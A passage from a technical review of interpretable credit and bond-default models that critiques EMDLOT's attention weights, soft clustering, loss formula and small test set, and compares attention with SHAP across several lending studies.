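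Thielmann and colleagues tuned the models and tested them on 2,092 held-out FICO applications. NAMformer scored 0.780, the FT-Transformer 0.777 and an ordinary neural additive model 0.776. In a separate five-fold test, NAMformer averaged 0.788 and the FT-Transformer 0.790, with standard deviations of 0.021 and 0.010. Differences of a few thousandths therefore mean little, though the linear model's deficit of almost 0.03 is more noticeable.

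Results for the same data vary more between studies than between good models. Chen, Lin and colleagues report an AUC of 0.806 ± 0.025 for the two-layer Duke model and 0.805 ± 0.024 for a single-layer version, so the extra layer made no measurable difference. In *An interpretable credit risk assessment model with boundary sample identification*, Zhang et al. (2025) obtained 0.775 for logistic regression and 0.792 for XGBoost in five-fold tests, a gap of 0.017. Data preparation and different splits may explain much of the variation between studies.

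Zhang et al. reached an AUC of 0.799 with a hybrid that sends some borrowers to a logistic regression and others to a neural network explained by SHAP. Contributions are exact only for borrowers sent to the logistic regression. The hybrid's large lead over other neural networks is doubtful because the AUCs reported for those networks equal the average of sensitivity and specificity. This suggests that Zhang et al. calculated them from yes-or-no decisions instead of probabilities, which usually lowers the AUC. They cite Nazemi and Fabozzi (2024), who study bond recovery rates, among earlier attempts to combine readable sub-models.

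The LendingClub test is stricter in one respect, because Schwartz and colleagues trained the models on loans up to July 2015 and tested them on later loans, from August 2015 to December 2018. The boosting machine did slightly better than XGBoost, and adding more than ten features brought no substantial improvement. However, they did not report uncertainty or tune the original models extensively.

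*KACDP* (Liu and Zhao, 2024) uses a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a curve for each connection. With a single layer, the network is an additive model. On the Give Me Some Credit data, coarse curves gave an AUC of 0.850, about the same as logistic regression, and finer curves raised it to 0.864. Much of the benefit usually credited to deep learning may therefore come from giving each feature a flexible curve. Liu and Zhao copied the logistic regression and XGBoost results from another paper and reported no uncertainty, so we can't rank the models by small differences.

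These studies suggest that additive models lose little or no accuracy compared with boosted trees on prepared credit tables, but the studies do not include the newest tabular foundation models. In the benchmark by Baesens and colleagues, TabPFN-3 led the best boosted trees by 0.014 on average, so additive models may trail the strongest opaque models by more than they trail boosted trees.

### From an exact equation to a readable rule

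An exact formula can be too long to read. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, started with a model consisting of one product, which a sigmoid function turns into a probability:

$$z = \alpha \prod_{j=1}^{m} x_j^{\beta_j}$$

They simplified it step by step and tested each version with five random seeds. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which equals the default rate for random guessing.

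| Version | LendingClub | Credit default data |
|---|---|---|
| Full equation | 0.886 | 0.380 |
| Fewer features | 0.885 | 0.377 |
| Fewer features, directions only | 0.642 | 0.381 |
| Scorecard with integer points | 0.329 | 0.303 |
| Random guessing | 0.101 | 0.221 |

Cutting the LendingClub equation from 42 features to about six barely reduced its predictive performance. Keeping only the direction of each effect reduced performance considerably on LendingClub but did no harm on the other dataset. The scorecards did badly because they recorded only whether each value was above or below the median. Lumadjeng and colleagues fixed that threshold deliberately, so a scorecard with carefully chosen thresholds should lose less performance. They included no opaque models in the comparison, so the results show how much performance is lost by simplifying this equation but not how much is lost by choosing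 a readable model over an opaque one.

In a small survey, readers also disagreed about which forms were readable. The 14 finance and risk professionals preferred the directional rule in 57% of their assessments and the point-based forms in 29%, while the 20 AI researchers preferred the point-based forms in 72% of theirs.

The LendingClub rule predicts default when the interest received and the time since the last payment are high, and the total and last payments are low. A lender learns these inputs only after granting the loan, which was also the flaw with the last-payment amount in the earlier LendingClub rule network. The flaw is obvious to anyone who reads the rule, which supports Rudin's point that readable models help people find faults in their data.

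### Feature preparation, sequences and text

*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), Duke's original contest paper, gives a likely reason for the small performance gaps between models on tabular data. Each of the 23 FICO features is meaningful on its own, and most algorithms perform almost equally well on such data, perhaps after a little feature engineering. Features such as the share of accounts never in arrears already summarise years of payments, so the credit bureau has done much of the feature extraction that a deep network would otherwise have to do.

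Raw transactions and text have no such columns, so an additive model can use them only after they are summarised, which loses information that nuFormer was designed to keep. nuFormer's gain of roughly 0.009 in AUC is larger than the gaps between additive and opaque models in the table of AUCs. Analysts might recover some of that gain by designing better features, but the Nubank comparison does not show how much.

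A lender could also use a transformer to reduce the transaction history to a single score and include that score as one feature in an additive model. Every contribution would again be exact. But if the largest contribution were +1.5 from transaction history, the applicant would not know which transactions mattered, and the lender would need another method to find out.

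## A bond-default model with soft clustering and three levels of attention

Bond issuers publish quarterly accounts and a long prospectus. As with raw bank transactions, an additive model can use this material only after someone has summarised it. EMDLOT, a network that Lu and colleagues published in September 2025, takes both the accounts and the prospectus as input and classifies Chinese issuers as performing, extended (having postponed repayment) or defaulted.

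Lu and colleagues call EMDLOT intrinsically interpretable and contrast it with black boxes that need SHAP or LIME. They base this claim on attention weights at three levels and on soft clustering, which lets each firm belong partly to several groups.

### A memory that fades with time

A time-aware LSTM reads the quarterly figures. An ordinary LSTM is a recurrent network that carries a memory $c$ from one report to the next and treats two reports the same way whether they are three months or a year apart. The time-aware version first shrinks the old memory by an amount that depends on the gap $\Delta_t$, in months:

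$$T_t = \sigma(W_T \Delta_t + b_T), \qquad \tilde c_{t-1} = T_t \odot c_{t-1}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The rest is a standard LSTM:

$$c_t = f_t \odot \tilde c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The vector $g_t$ holds new content from the current report. The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ set how much old memory to keep, how much new content to add and how much to pass on.

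If one component of the memory has $W_T = -0.3$ and $b_T = 2.4$, the network keeps 82% of that component after three months and 23% after a year, before the other gates act. But the formula does not guarantee fading, because training sets $W_T$, and a positive value makes the network keep more of the component after a longer gap. Anyone with the trained network can check the sign of $W_T$ for each component.

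It is unclear how much the time-aware part helps. Lu and colleagues use multiple imputation to fill in missing values with statistical estimates. If they measured the gaps after this step, nearly all would be three months and $T_t$ would hardly vary. They also never compared the time-aware LSTM with an ordinary one while keeping everything else the same.

### Three sets of attention weights

The text comes from two chapters of the prospectus, "Important Notice" and "Risk Factor". One language model extracts the key content of each chapter, and another turns each extract into 768 numbers. A statistical compression then leaves 40 numbers per chapter, which together keep 77% of the variation. Attention blends the two chapter vectors $h_j$:

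$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(w^\top \tanh(h_j)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(w^\top \tanh(h_k)/\tau)}, \qquad h_{\text{text}} = \sum_j \alpha_j h_j$$

The same formula weights the numerical indicators, of which 32 describe the firm and 36 the economy. A third attention step sets the shares of text and numbers in the final vector:

$$z_{\text{fusion}} = \beta_{\text{text}}\, z_{\text{text}} + \beta_{\text{num}}\, z_{\text{num}}$$

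Averaged over ten runs, the numerical data received 78.10% of the weight and the text 21.90%. Within the text, the risk-factor chapter received 59.17%, compared with 50% if the two chapters were weighted equally. The weight on a chapter cannot show which disclosed risks mattered, because the network receives only the 40 numbers.

These percentages depend on the temperature $\tau$, since a higher temperature makes the weights more even. For the split between text and numbers, Lu and colleagues searched temperatures between 1 and 3 and chose 2.6. For a firm with the average weights, the same scores would give the numerical data 96% at a temperature of 1 and 75% at 3. A retrained network would adjust its scores, so the real change might be smaller, but the 78% still does not measure how much the prediction depends on the accounts.

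Multiplying the weights across levels also doesn't give an indicator's share of the decision, so an indicator with 10% of the numerical weight can't be said to account for 7.8% of the decision. The printed equations leave open whether the attention over indicators comes before or after the LSTM. If it comes before, each weight applies to one indicator, but the LSTM then processes the blend non-linearly. If it comes after, the LSTM has already mixed the indicators and the quarters. Either way, EMDLOT fails at least one of the conditions for exact contributions.

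### What cluster memberships can explain

A small network, $f_{\text{cluster}}$, turns the final vector into memberships in $K$ clusters. The prediction is a weighted average of the clusters' predictions:

$$\pi = \text{softmax}\big(f_{\text{cluster}}(z_{\text{fusion}})\big), \qquad \hat y = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, P(c_k)$$

Here $c_k$ is a learned vector for the centre of cluster $k$, and $P(c_k)$ gives the probabilities of the three classes. EMDLOT has eight clusters, but three are enough to show how the formula works.

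| Cluster | Membership | Default risk | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1% | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 5% | 1.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 40% | 4.0 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 6.1 |

The firm's default risk is 6.1%, and about two thirds of it comes from the cluster with the smallest membership. An analyst who correctly reported that the firm belongs mainly to a low-risk group would miss the main source of risk. It is more useful to report each cluster's membership weight multiplied by its default risk, just as it is more useful to report attention weights multiplied by their values.

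If $P$ depends only on the cluster, this is a good partial explanation. The network then has eight fixed sets of probabilities, which fit on one page, and every firm's prediction is an exact weighted average of them. The zero point then represents a cluster with no default risk.

The printed formula supports this reading, because $c_k$ is the only input to $P$. However, Lu and colleagues also call the design a "mixture-of-experts", in which several prediction networks usually each take the case's own data as input. If EMDLOT's networks did this, the 40% in the table would apply only to this firm, and another firm with the same memberships could have a different risk. Checking the code would show which inputs the networks use.

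Even if $P$ depends only on the cluster, the memberships remain unexplained. All differences between firms must then pass through $f_{\text{cluster}}$, an ordinary opaque network. Moving just 0.05 of the membership from cluster A to cluster C would raise the firm's default risk from 6.1% to 8.05%. The formula doesn't show what in the accounts caused such a shift, which an investor would want to know.

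### Models of patients behind the design

The design comes from medicine. In *Temporal Phenotyping using Deep Predictive Clustering of Disease Progression*, Lee and van der Schaar (2020) grouped patients by what was likely to happen to them next. Their encoder summarises a patient's history, a second network chooses a cluster, and a third predicts the outcome from the centre of that cluster. Baytas and colleagues (2017), who introduced the time-aware LSTM, had earlier grouped patients without using their outcomes. Lee and van der Schaar argue that such groups carry little information about prognosis.

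Aguiar, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Learning of Cluster-based Feature Importance for Electronic Health Record Time-series*, added attention over features and time, and loss terms for rare outcomes and for clusters that collapse into one. They report that their model beat others by at least 4% on the relevant measures in two hospital datasets. In their diagram, the network draws one cluster at random according to the memberships, and the predictor takes only that cluster's vector as input. This is further evidence that $P$ in EMDLOT depends on the cluster alone, although EMDLOT averages over the clusters instead of drawing one.

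EMDLOT also starts training much as Lee and van der Schaar's model does. The K-means algorithm sorts the encoder's vectors into a chosen number of groups, and the membership network first learns to reproduce those groups. Noroozizadeh, Weiss and Chen (2023), in *Temporal Supervised Contrastive Learning for Modeling Patient Risk Progression*, criticise both medical models for this step, because a different clustering algorithm or number of clusters could change the results drastically. Lu and colleagues tried between two and eight clusters and chose eight, the most they tried, so a wider search might have produced different groups.

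Noroozizadeh and colleagues also point out that predicting from a patient's assigned cluster is less accurate than using the original network, because the cluster only approximates the patient's own vector. EMDLOT's soft memberships should lose less information than a single assignment, but they still reduce the whole record to eight numbers.

The clusters may not correspond to different causes either. *T-Phenotype* (2023) notes that Lee and van der Schaar's method does not guarantee any link between its clusters and patterns over time in the data. A firm that suddenly runs out of cash and one whose debts have grown for years may have the same default risk. Training a model on outcomes does little to separate them, but Lu and colleagues interpret their clusters as different routes to default.

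### A balance term that appears to have the wrong sign

EMDLOT's training minimises a loss with three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \lambda_{\text{dist}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}} + \lambda_{\text{clus}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clus}}$$

The first is the usual penalty for wrong predictions. Lu and colleagues say that the second encourages even use of the clusters, and their printed formula for it is equivalent to

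$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}} = \frac{\sum_k \bar\pi_k \log(1/\bar\pi_k)}{\log K}$$

where $\bar\pi_k$ is the average membership in cluster $k$ across a batch of firms. This is the entropy of cluster use, scaled to run from 0 when every firm is in one cluster to 1 when all clusters have equal shares. Its weight in the loss, 0.035, is positive. Minimising the printed formula would therefore push firms towards a single cluster, the opposite of the stated aim.

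The mistake may be only in the printed formula. In the one run for which Lu and colleagues give cluster sizes, they were quite even, with a scaled entropy of about 0.98. But this does not prove that the code has the right sign, since the K-means initialization or the prediction loss could also have kept the clusters in use.

Lee and van der Schaar minimise an entropy, but they calculate it for each patient separately. Suppose one case belongs wholly to the first of two clusters and another wholly to the second. Each has zero entropy, but their average membership is half and half, which has the highest possible entropy. Minimising each case's entropy makes its membership clearer, while minimising the entropy of the average membership empties clusters.

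The third term is minus the average distance between cluster centres:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clus}} = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j} \lVert c_i - c_j \rVert_2$$

It pushes the centres apart, but two distant centres can still have the same default risk. Lee and van der Schaar instead push apart the outcomes that the clusters predict, so their clusters are more likely to differ in risk.

### Eight troubled firms in the test set

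The data cover 1,994 firms that issued bonds on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges between 2015 and 2024. Only 24 were extended and 14 defaulted, together 1.9% of the total. *Variational Modelling of Temporal Ehrs for Phenotypic Clustering*, a later medical paper, reports that earlier clustering models struggled with several highly imbalanced classes, and the bond data are an extreme case of such imbalance. The training set has 1,565 performing, 19 extended and 11 defaulted firms, and the test set has 391, 5 and 3, respectively.

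Lu and colleagues balanced the training set with SMOTE, which creates artificial cases by interpolating between real ones. Of the 1,565 defaulted examples in the balanced set, 1,554 are artificial. Some of these probably describe impossible firms, because EMDLOT's inputs include debts, assets and the debt-to-asset ratio, and SMOTE interpolates the ratio instead of calculating it from the other two. Suppose one firm has debts of 90, assets of 100 and a ratio of 0.9, and another has debts of 100, assets of 1,000 and a ratio of 0.1. The artificial firm halfway between them has debts of 95, assets of 550 and a recorded ratio of 0.5, although 95/550 is 0.17.

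Balancing also distorts the probabilities. The network learns from data with equal numbers of defaulted and performing firms, but in reality performing firms outnumber defaulted ones by about 140 to 1. Without a correction, the default risks attached to the clusters will probably be far too high to read as real default rates.

### How large is EMDLOT's lead?

Lu and colleagues emphasise macro recall, which averages the shares of performing, extended and defaulted firms that a model correctly identifies. They also report mean average precision, which is high when the model ranks the true members of each class near the top for that class. The table gives averages over ten runs, with standard deviations in brackets for recall.

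| Model | Macro recall | F1 | Mean average precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.5110 (0.0753) | 0.5324 | 0.6040 | 0.9346 |
| Random forest | 0.6261 (0.0743) | 0.6984 | 0.7369 | 0.9805 |
| XGBoost | 0.5806 (0.0884) | 0.6010 | 0.6851 | 0.9873 |
| LSTM | 0.6703 (0.1233) | 0.6893 | 0.8006 | 0.9422 |
| EMDLOT | 0.7547 (0.0670) | 0.7734 | 0.8323 | 0.9435 |

The test set contains three defaulted firms, so identifying one more raises recall for that class by 0.33 and macro recall by 0.11. EMDLOT's lead over the LSTM is smaller, at 0.084. A model that correctly classified every performing firm, three of the five extended firms and two of the three defaulted firms would have a macro recall of 0.756, almost exactly EMDLOT's average.

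Lu and colleagues describe EMDLOT as significantly better, but its lead over the LSTM in recall is about 1.9 standard errors if the runs are independent, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Its lead in F1 is somewhat clearer, at about 2.3 standard errors. These standard errors reflect variation between runs, so they understate the uncertainty about new firms. In a sample of three defaulters, a model that catches two thirds of defaulters in the long run would catch all three 30% of the time, and one or none 26% of the time.

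Lu and colleagues counted a run only if the model predicted all three classes. They dropped the support vector machine because it never produced a valid run. This rule hides failures, because a model that never predicted default on half its random seeds could still get a good average from the other half. An investor who trains a model once needs to know how often it fails.

Lu and colleagues describe a training set and a test set but no separate validation set. If they tuned EMDLOT on the test firms, its scores are too optimistic, and the effect could be large because there were only eight troubled firms.

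XGBoost's AUC is 0.044 higher than EMDLOT's. Lu and colleagues discount this gap because they think AUC favours the majority class, but AUC compares cases from different classes, so it does not depend on how common each class is. A high AUC with low recall can mean that a model ranks firms well but has a poor cut-off. With a lower cut-off, XGBoost might catch more troubled firms but also raise more false alarms. The cut-off is probably not the whole explanation, since EMDLOT also leads on mean average precision, which needs no cut-off.

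### Removing the text, the clusters and the attention

The ablations removed one component at a time.

| Version | Macro recall | F1 | Mean average precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full EMDLOT | 0.7547 | 0.7734 | 0.8323 | 0.9435 |
| Without text | 0.6588 | 0.6680 | 0.7573 | 0.9029 |
| Without soft clustering | 0.5773 | 0.6265 | 0.7141 | 0.9867 |
| Without attention | 0.4473 | 0.4873 | 0.5089 | 0.7336 |

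Without text, EMDLOT did slightly worse than the ordinary LSTM on all four measures, even though it still had the time-aware memory, the clusters and the attention. The full model's lead may therefore come mostly from the prospectus text. But without the numerical data, the model failed to train.

Removing the soft clustering raised the AUC and lowered every other metric. The higher AUC fits Noroozizadeh and colleagues' criticism that clusters discard information, but the lower mean average precision suggests that the clusters also helped with the rare classes. With so few troubled firms, either effect could be partly due to chance.

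Lu and colleagues conclude from the last row that attention is irreplaceable. But the ordinary LSTM also has no attention, and its recall was 0.67. EMDLOT without attention had lower recall than every other model in the comparison, including a single decision tree. More likely, removing attention left a badly designed or badly tuned network. A fairer ablation would replace each attention step with a plain average and tune the new network separately.

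Even a fair ablation would show only that the attention step helps prediction, not that its weights identify the inputs behind a prediction. If the later layers use only cash flow, removing the attention step that passes it to them would make the predictions worse, even if leverage had most of the attention weight.

### Attention maps of mostly healthy firms

Lu and colleagues show the average attention to financial indicators in each cluster over eight quarters, from Q-8 to Q-1. In clusters 0, 1, 5, 6 and 7, the cash flows from investing and financing had high weights that peaked in Q-1. In clusters 2 and 3, the debt-to-asset ratio and the return on assets were more prominent, and cluster 4 combined both patterns. Lu and colleagues infer that some firms default after sudden cash shortages and others after years of poor investment.

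They also report how many firms of each class fell into each cluster in one run.

| Cluster | Performing | Extended | Defaulted | Extended or defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 219 | 2 | 3 | 2.2% |
| 1 | 220 | 2 | 0 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 93 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 262 | 3 | 2 | 1.9% |
| 4 | 295 | 3 | 2 | 1.7% |
| 5 | 288 | 2 | 2 | 1.4% |
| 6 | 287 | 3 | 2 | 1.7% |
| 7 | 292 | 9 | 3 | 3.9% |

At least 96% of the firms in every cluster were performing, so a cluster average mostly reflects performing firms and provides very little information about what precedes default. If the maps and the table come from the same run, the account of why firms in cluster 2 default is about a cluster with no defaults. If they come from different runs, the cluster numbers may not match, so readers cannot connect the maps to the default rates.

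The timing is also doubtful. Lu and colleagues removed the last two quarters before each default to make the model predict early, yet they conclude that cash flow gains importance in the quarter before default. If Q-1 is the last quarter in the network's input, it falls about three quarters before default, and performing firms have no default date to count back from.

Lu and colleagues call cluster 7 high-risk and suggest the firms in cluster 2 are high quality. But if the 38 troubled firms were scattered at random, a cluster of 93 firms would contain none of them about 16% of the time. A rough chi-squared test on the whole table suggests that differences this large between clusters would arise by chance about one time in six. Cluster 7 may really be riskier, but its 12 troubled firms are too few to establish that. The table also covers all 1,994 firms, including those whose outcomes the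 network saw in training.

Lu and colleagues find it reassuring that the weights agree with financial research. This agreement is fairly weak evidence of plausibility, because analysts already associate most of the 32 financial indicators with default. They could read a cash-flow pattern as a liquidity crisis, a leverage pattern as accumulated debt, and a mixture as both, so almost any attention map would have made economic sense. The weights also have no sign, so they cannot support the claim that GDP growth goes with lower default risk.

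The network could also be attending to GDP because it indicates the approximate date. Four of the five economic indicators with the most attention were measures of GDP, which is the same for every firm in a given quarter and mostly rises over the years. If the records of performing firms run to 2024 and those of defaulters stop earlier, the network could identify many defaulters by when their records end.

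### Tests that would check the explanations

Most tests of these explanations require only the trained network. The split between text and numbers is the easiest to test because only one number can vary. Researchers could hold a firm's vectors fixed, move the numerical share from 0 to 1 and plot the log-odds of default. A flat curve would show that the 78% is uninformative about that firm's risk. For the indicators, they could swap the weights of two firms from the same quarter. They could also train new networks with equal weights to address Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to changing weights in isolation.

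In a second test, researchers could replace each troubled firm's cash-flow figures with those of a similar performing firm, adjust any ratios that depend on them, and run the network again. If cash flow was the main reason for the high risk estimate, the estimate should fall more than it does after equally large changes to other indicators. Recording cluster memberships before and after would also show which changes move a firm out of a risky cluster, which soft clustering does not explain. To test the date shortcut, researchers could cut performing firms' records so that they end in the same quarters as defaulters' records, then retrain the network.

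These changes would also show whether the raw weights are the right numbers to report. At the cluster level, researchers could count how often a firm's largest membership and its largest product $\pi_k P(c_k)$ correspond to different clusters. At the indicator level, they could rank indicators by weight and by weight multiplied by its gradient, then check which ranking better predicts the effect of replacing the data.

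Finally, the explanations should be compared across random seeds, including those that Lu and colleagues discarded. Cluster labels are arbitrary, so the comparison should measure how often the same pairs of firms fall in the same cluster and check whether each firm keeps the same top indicators. Dividing the firms into five groups and testing on each in turn would put each of the 14 defaulted firms in a test set once. Misclassifying one of them would then lower macro recall by 0.024 instead of 0.11.

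## How other lending and corporate default studies use attention

In *Why Bonds Fail Differently?* (2025), Lu and colleagues offer EMDLOT's attention weights as a built-in explanation. Researchers in finance often use attention this way, but mostly in models of share prices rather than borrowers. Few of the credit studies that use attention check whether the weights explain the predictions, and several rely on SHAP for explanations instead.

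### How common attention and SHAP are

Mohsin and Nasim (2025), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, reviewed explanation methods in finance. They began with 6,086 papers, narrowed these to 323 and examined 30 closely. They report that attention, SHAP and feature importance were the most common methods. Unlike Lu and colleagues, they classify attention as a post hoc method.

Their table has 30 entries but lists two papers twice, so it covers 28 papers. Of these, 14 use attention as an explanation and five use SHAP. Eleven of the 14 attention papers forecast share prices or other time series, and one detects fraudulent accounts. Only two, a 2018 model of peer-to-peer loans and a 2020 model of online credit payments, concern people who fail to repay. All five SHAP papers concern credit, although one entry must be a mistake, because the paper dates from 2015 and SHAP from 2017.

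In this small sample, attention is mainly used to explain market forecasts, and SHAP to explain credit models. The sample is little guide to what lenders do in practice, because Mohsin and Nasim kept only papers with at least 50 citations and their search terms included "attention mechanism" and "SHAP", which favours papers that mention either one.

### Attention over an applicant's features

Qiu et al. (2025), in *Economic insights into credit risk*, trained a "Gated Transformer" on LendingClub loans. Like the FT-Transformer, it turns each column into a vector and mixes the vectors with attention. It then multiplies each vector by a gate, a value between 0 and 1 that the network computes for each applicant.

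Qiu et al. say that the gates make the model more interpretable, but they report no gate values or attention maps, so readers cannot judge even whether the explanations look plausible. The gates would also be hard to interpret, because attention has already mixed other columns into the income vector before a gate acts on it. The network then adds the ungated vector back, so a gate of zero would not remove income from the calculation.

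Qiu et al. report an AUC of 0.852 for their model, compared with 0.829 for the FT-Transformer and 0.764 for CatBoost, a boosted-tree method. The lead of almost 0.09 over CatBoost is far larger than the gaps in most credit comparisons. Part of it may come from weak tuning, since they allowed CatBoost at most 150 trees. Replacing the gated design with an ordinary transformer lowered the AUC to 0.840, and removing attention lowered it to 0.836. These ablations suggest that both the gated design and attention help prediction, but they don't test whether either explains the model's decisions.

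*TransCORALNet* (2023), a transformer for supply-chain borrowers with little credit history, shows its attention weights. It averages the attention between each pair of features separately for defaulters and non-defaulters, then compares the averages. For example, it treats high attention between "technological enterprise" and "average daily credit balance" as a sign of likely default.

This comparison shows which attention patterns accompany default, but not whether they raise the estimated risk. Suppose a pair of features has an average weight of 0.30 for defaulters and 0.20 for non-defaulters, and a value of −1 for both groups. The pair then contributes −0.30 for defaulters and −0.20 for non-defaulters, so the extra attention it gets among defaulters lowers their estimated risk.

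### Loan officers' notes

Small firms often have thin credit files, so some lenders send an officer to visit the applicant and write an assessment. Stevenson, Mues and Bravo (2020), in *The value of text for small business default prediction*, studied 60,000 loans assessed this way by a South American lender, about 9,550 of which defaulted. They fed the officers' notes to BERT and combined its output with 26 ordinary features, such as sales and the age of the business.

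| AUC on held-out loans | Text only | Ordinary features only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| New customers | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Existing customers | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The notes predict default on their own but do not improve predictions when added to the ordinary features. A map of BERT's attention could still highlight sensible words, and a credit officer might conclude that those words had improved the decision. Comparing the models with and without text shows that, on average, they did not. Stevenson and colleagues also use this comparison to study how the text changes the predicted probabilities and the importance of other features.

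The length of a note may matter as well as its wording. Short notes were more common among borrowers who repaid, which suggests that officers wrote more about loans that worried them. In 2014 the lender changed its procedure, and the average note for a new customer fell from 184 words in the training data to 37. The text-only model's AUC for new customers fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. A map of highlighted words would not have shown whether the model had partly learned to associate long notes with default.

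Other researchers have found text more useful. *Credit Default Prediction from User-Generated Text*, a study of peer-to-peer loans, reports that even short texts by LendingClub borrowers improved predictions significantly. In a comparison of six network designs, simple networks that average word vectors performed about as well as BERT. If such a network has a linear output, a lender can calculate exactly how much each word contributes to the prediction. A lender with short loan descriptions might therefore lose little accuracy by choosing this more interpretable design over BERT.

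### Attention over years of company accounts

In *A transformer-based model for default prediction in mid-cap corporate markets*, Korangi, Mues and Bravo (2021) used data on US companies worth less than $10 billion from 1990 to 2020. Their transformer takes accounting ratios, market indices and daily share prices, and estimates the chance of default within each of six periods, ranging from three months to three years. A conference abstract of the study, *A deep learning transformer-based model for default prediction in mid-cap corporate markets*, gives an AUC of 0.821 for the transformer, compared with 0.727 for XGBoost and 0.648 for logistic regression.

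Korangi and colleagues argue that transformers are more interpretable than recurrent networks because they use the whole sequence at once and their attention can be shown in heat maps. They cite Wiegreffe and Pinter as finding that attention weights help explain predictions. That is a generous reading, since Wiegreffe and Pinter mainly showed that one argument against using attention as explanation failed.

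Two features of the design make its heat maps hard to use as explanations. After the attention layers, the network keeps only the largest value of each vector component across all time periods. If a component has values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 in three quarters, only the 0.9 is kept, and the attention weights don't show which quarters were dropped. The network also makes all six predictions from the same encoded history, so a single heat map cannot explain why a firm might have a low risk over three months and a high risk over three years.

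Korangi and colleagues use Shapley values for the three data sources as their main explanation of what drives default risk. These values measure how much the model's performance improves when each source is added to the others. The study measures performance with the Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUC − 1, so an AUC of 0.821 gives a Gini of 0.642. Three sources have only eight combinations, so no sampling is needed.

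This does intervene on the data, but across the whole dataset, so it shows which source made the model accurate, not why one firm received a high estimate. The abstract also reports that accounting data had the highest relative importance, at 30%. That cannot be a share of the total, because the largest of three shares must be at least a third. If it means 0.30 points of the 0.642 Gini, accounting data would contribute about 47% of the performance.

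*AFT-Attentive BiLSTM* (Chohan, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) relies more heavily on attention. Its network predicts how long a firm has before financial distress. It processes up to ten years of 16 financial ratios forwards and backwards, then applies attention to the yearly vectors. The data cover 1,120 US firms, 312 of which became distressed.

The main measure is the C-index, the chance that the model correctly orders two firms by their time to distress. It was 0.821 with attention, 0.782 for an earlier version without it and 0.731 for a standard statistical model. But the validation score levelled off at about 0.68 during training, and Chohan and colleagues do not explain why the test score is so much higher.

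The definition of distress also calls for caution, because it includes a poor Altman Z-score as well as bankruptcy. The Z-score is calculated from accounting ratios, and one of them, working capital to total assets, is also an input to the network. For some firms, the network may therefore be partly recalculating the score rather than predicting failure.

Chohan and colleagues show the attention weights for eight firms. For one firm that failed in year 6, the weights peaked in years 5 and 6, while firms that survived had more even weights. Chohan and colleagues interpret the peaks as the moments when warning signs appeared. But each yearly vector already contains information from every other year, so a peak in year 5 does not necessarily reflect that year's accounts.

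The peaks also depended on the training data. Attention was concentrated on the final years when the network was trained without extra copies of distressed firms, and spread out when those copies were added. Chohan and colleagues count the wider spread as better interpretability, but their study doesn't show that the spread-out weights describe the network more accurately.

Chohan and colleagues acknowledge that the weights cannot identify which ratios mattered and that this would require SHAP or gradients. Yet they suggest that the model could be used to tell a regulator that a firm was flagged mainly because its profitability and liquidity had declined, which the weights cannot support. To test the weaker claim that the weights show which years mattered, they could replace the ratios for the highest-weighted year with those of the year before and see whether the predicted time to distress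 changes more than when they do the same for other years.

Che and colleagues (2024) also use an attention-based network to predict financial distress. According to *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling*, theirs is one of several studies that add company texts and links between firms to the usual financial data.

### A transformer explained with SHAP

*Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* uses SHAP to explain its model, although attention weights are available. Wu and colleagues studied 4,172 loans that a Chinese bank made to small farming businesses. Only 64 of the loans defaulted. They combined 21 ordinary features with loan officers' notes and 12 months of local data on drought, heavy rain, heat and cold. One transformer processed the climate data, and BERT processed the notes.

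The AUC rose from 0.609 with ordinary features alone to 0.747 with all three sources. Wu and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.745 to 0.748, which is much too narrow. The test set contains about 19 defaulters, and a standard approximation for a sample of that size gives an interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.87. Their interval is for the average of 5,000 resampled estimates, so it narrows with more resamples even if the number of borrowers stays the same.

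They then used SHAP to rank the four climate risks. Waterlogging by rain came first and drought second. For comparison, they also retrained the model with each risk added separately to the ordinary features.

| Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary features | 0.609 |
| With waterlogging | 0.667 |
| With heat | 0.617 |
| With drought | 0.608 |
| With cold | 0.581 |

Both methods put waterlogging first. However, adding drought did not improve the AUC and barely changed how the model ranked borrowers (a rank correlation of 0.985). This doesn't prove SHAP wrong, because SHAP measures how much drought moves the output of a model that also has the other climate data, and drought might matter only in combination with rain. With 19 defaulters, the differences in AUC could also be due to chance.

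Wu and colleagues calculated the SHAP averages for the 491 borrowers whose predictions improved most when they added the climate data. The averages therefore probably overstate how much climate affects a typical prediction.

The direction of the drought effect is more puzzling, because lower drought risk sometimes goes with a higher estimated chance of default in the SHAP charts. Wu and colleagues suggest that wetter soil makes flooding worse, or that farmers in regions with little drought manage water badly.

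A simpler explanation is that higher values on the drought scale mean less drought. In their printed formula, the daily index is 0 in normal conditions and falls as drought worsens, reaching −1.5 in a severe drought. The final index runs from 0 to 10 and averages 9.74. If they rescaled the index without reversing it, 10 means no drought and 0 means the worst drought. Drought would then be rare, like the other three risks, which average below 1 on scales where 0 means no hazard. The SHAP charts would also show that drought raises the risk of default, as one would expect.

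Only the code or data could show whether the scale is reversed. If it is, SHAP described the model correctly and the researchers found a plausible explanation for an effect in the wrong direction. Attention weights would not have exposed the problem, because they have no sign.

### What the studies tested

The table compares the five studies that report enough detail about both performance and explanations.

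| Study | Data | Result and comparison | Explanation offered | How far it was checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
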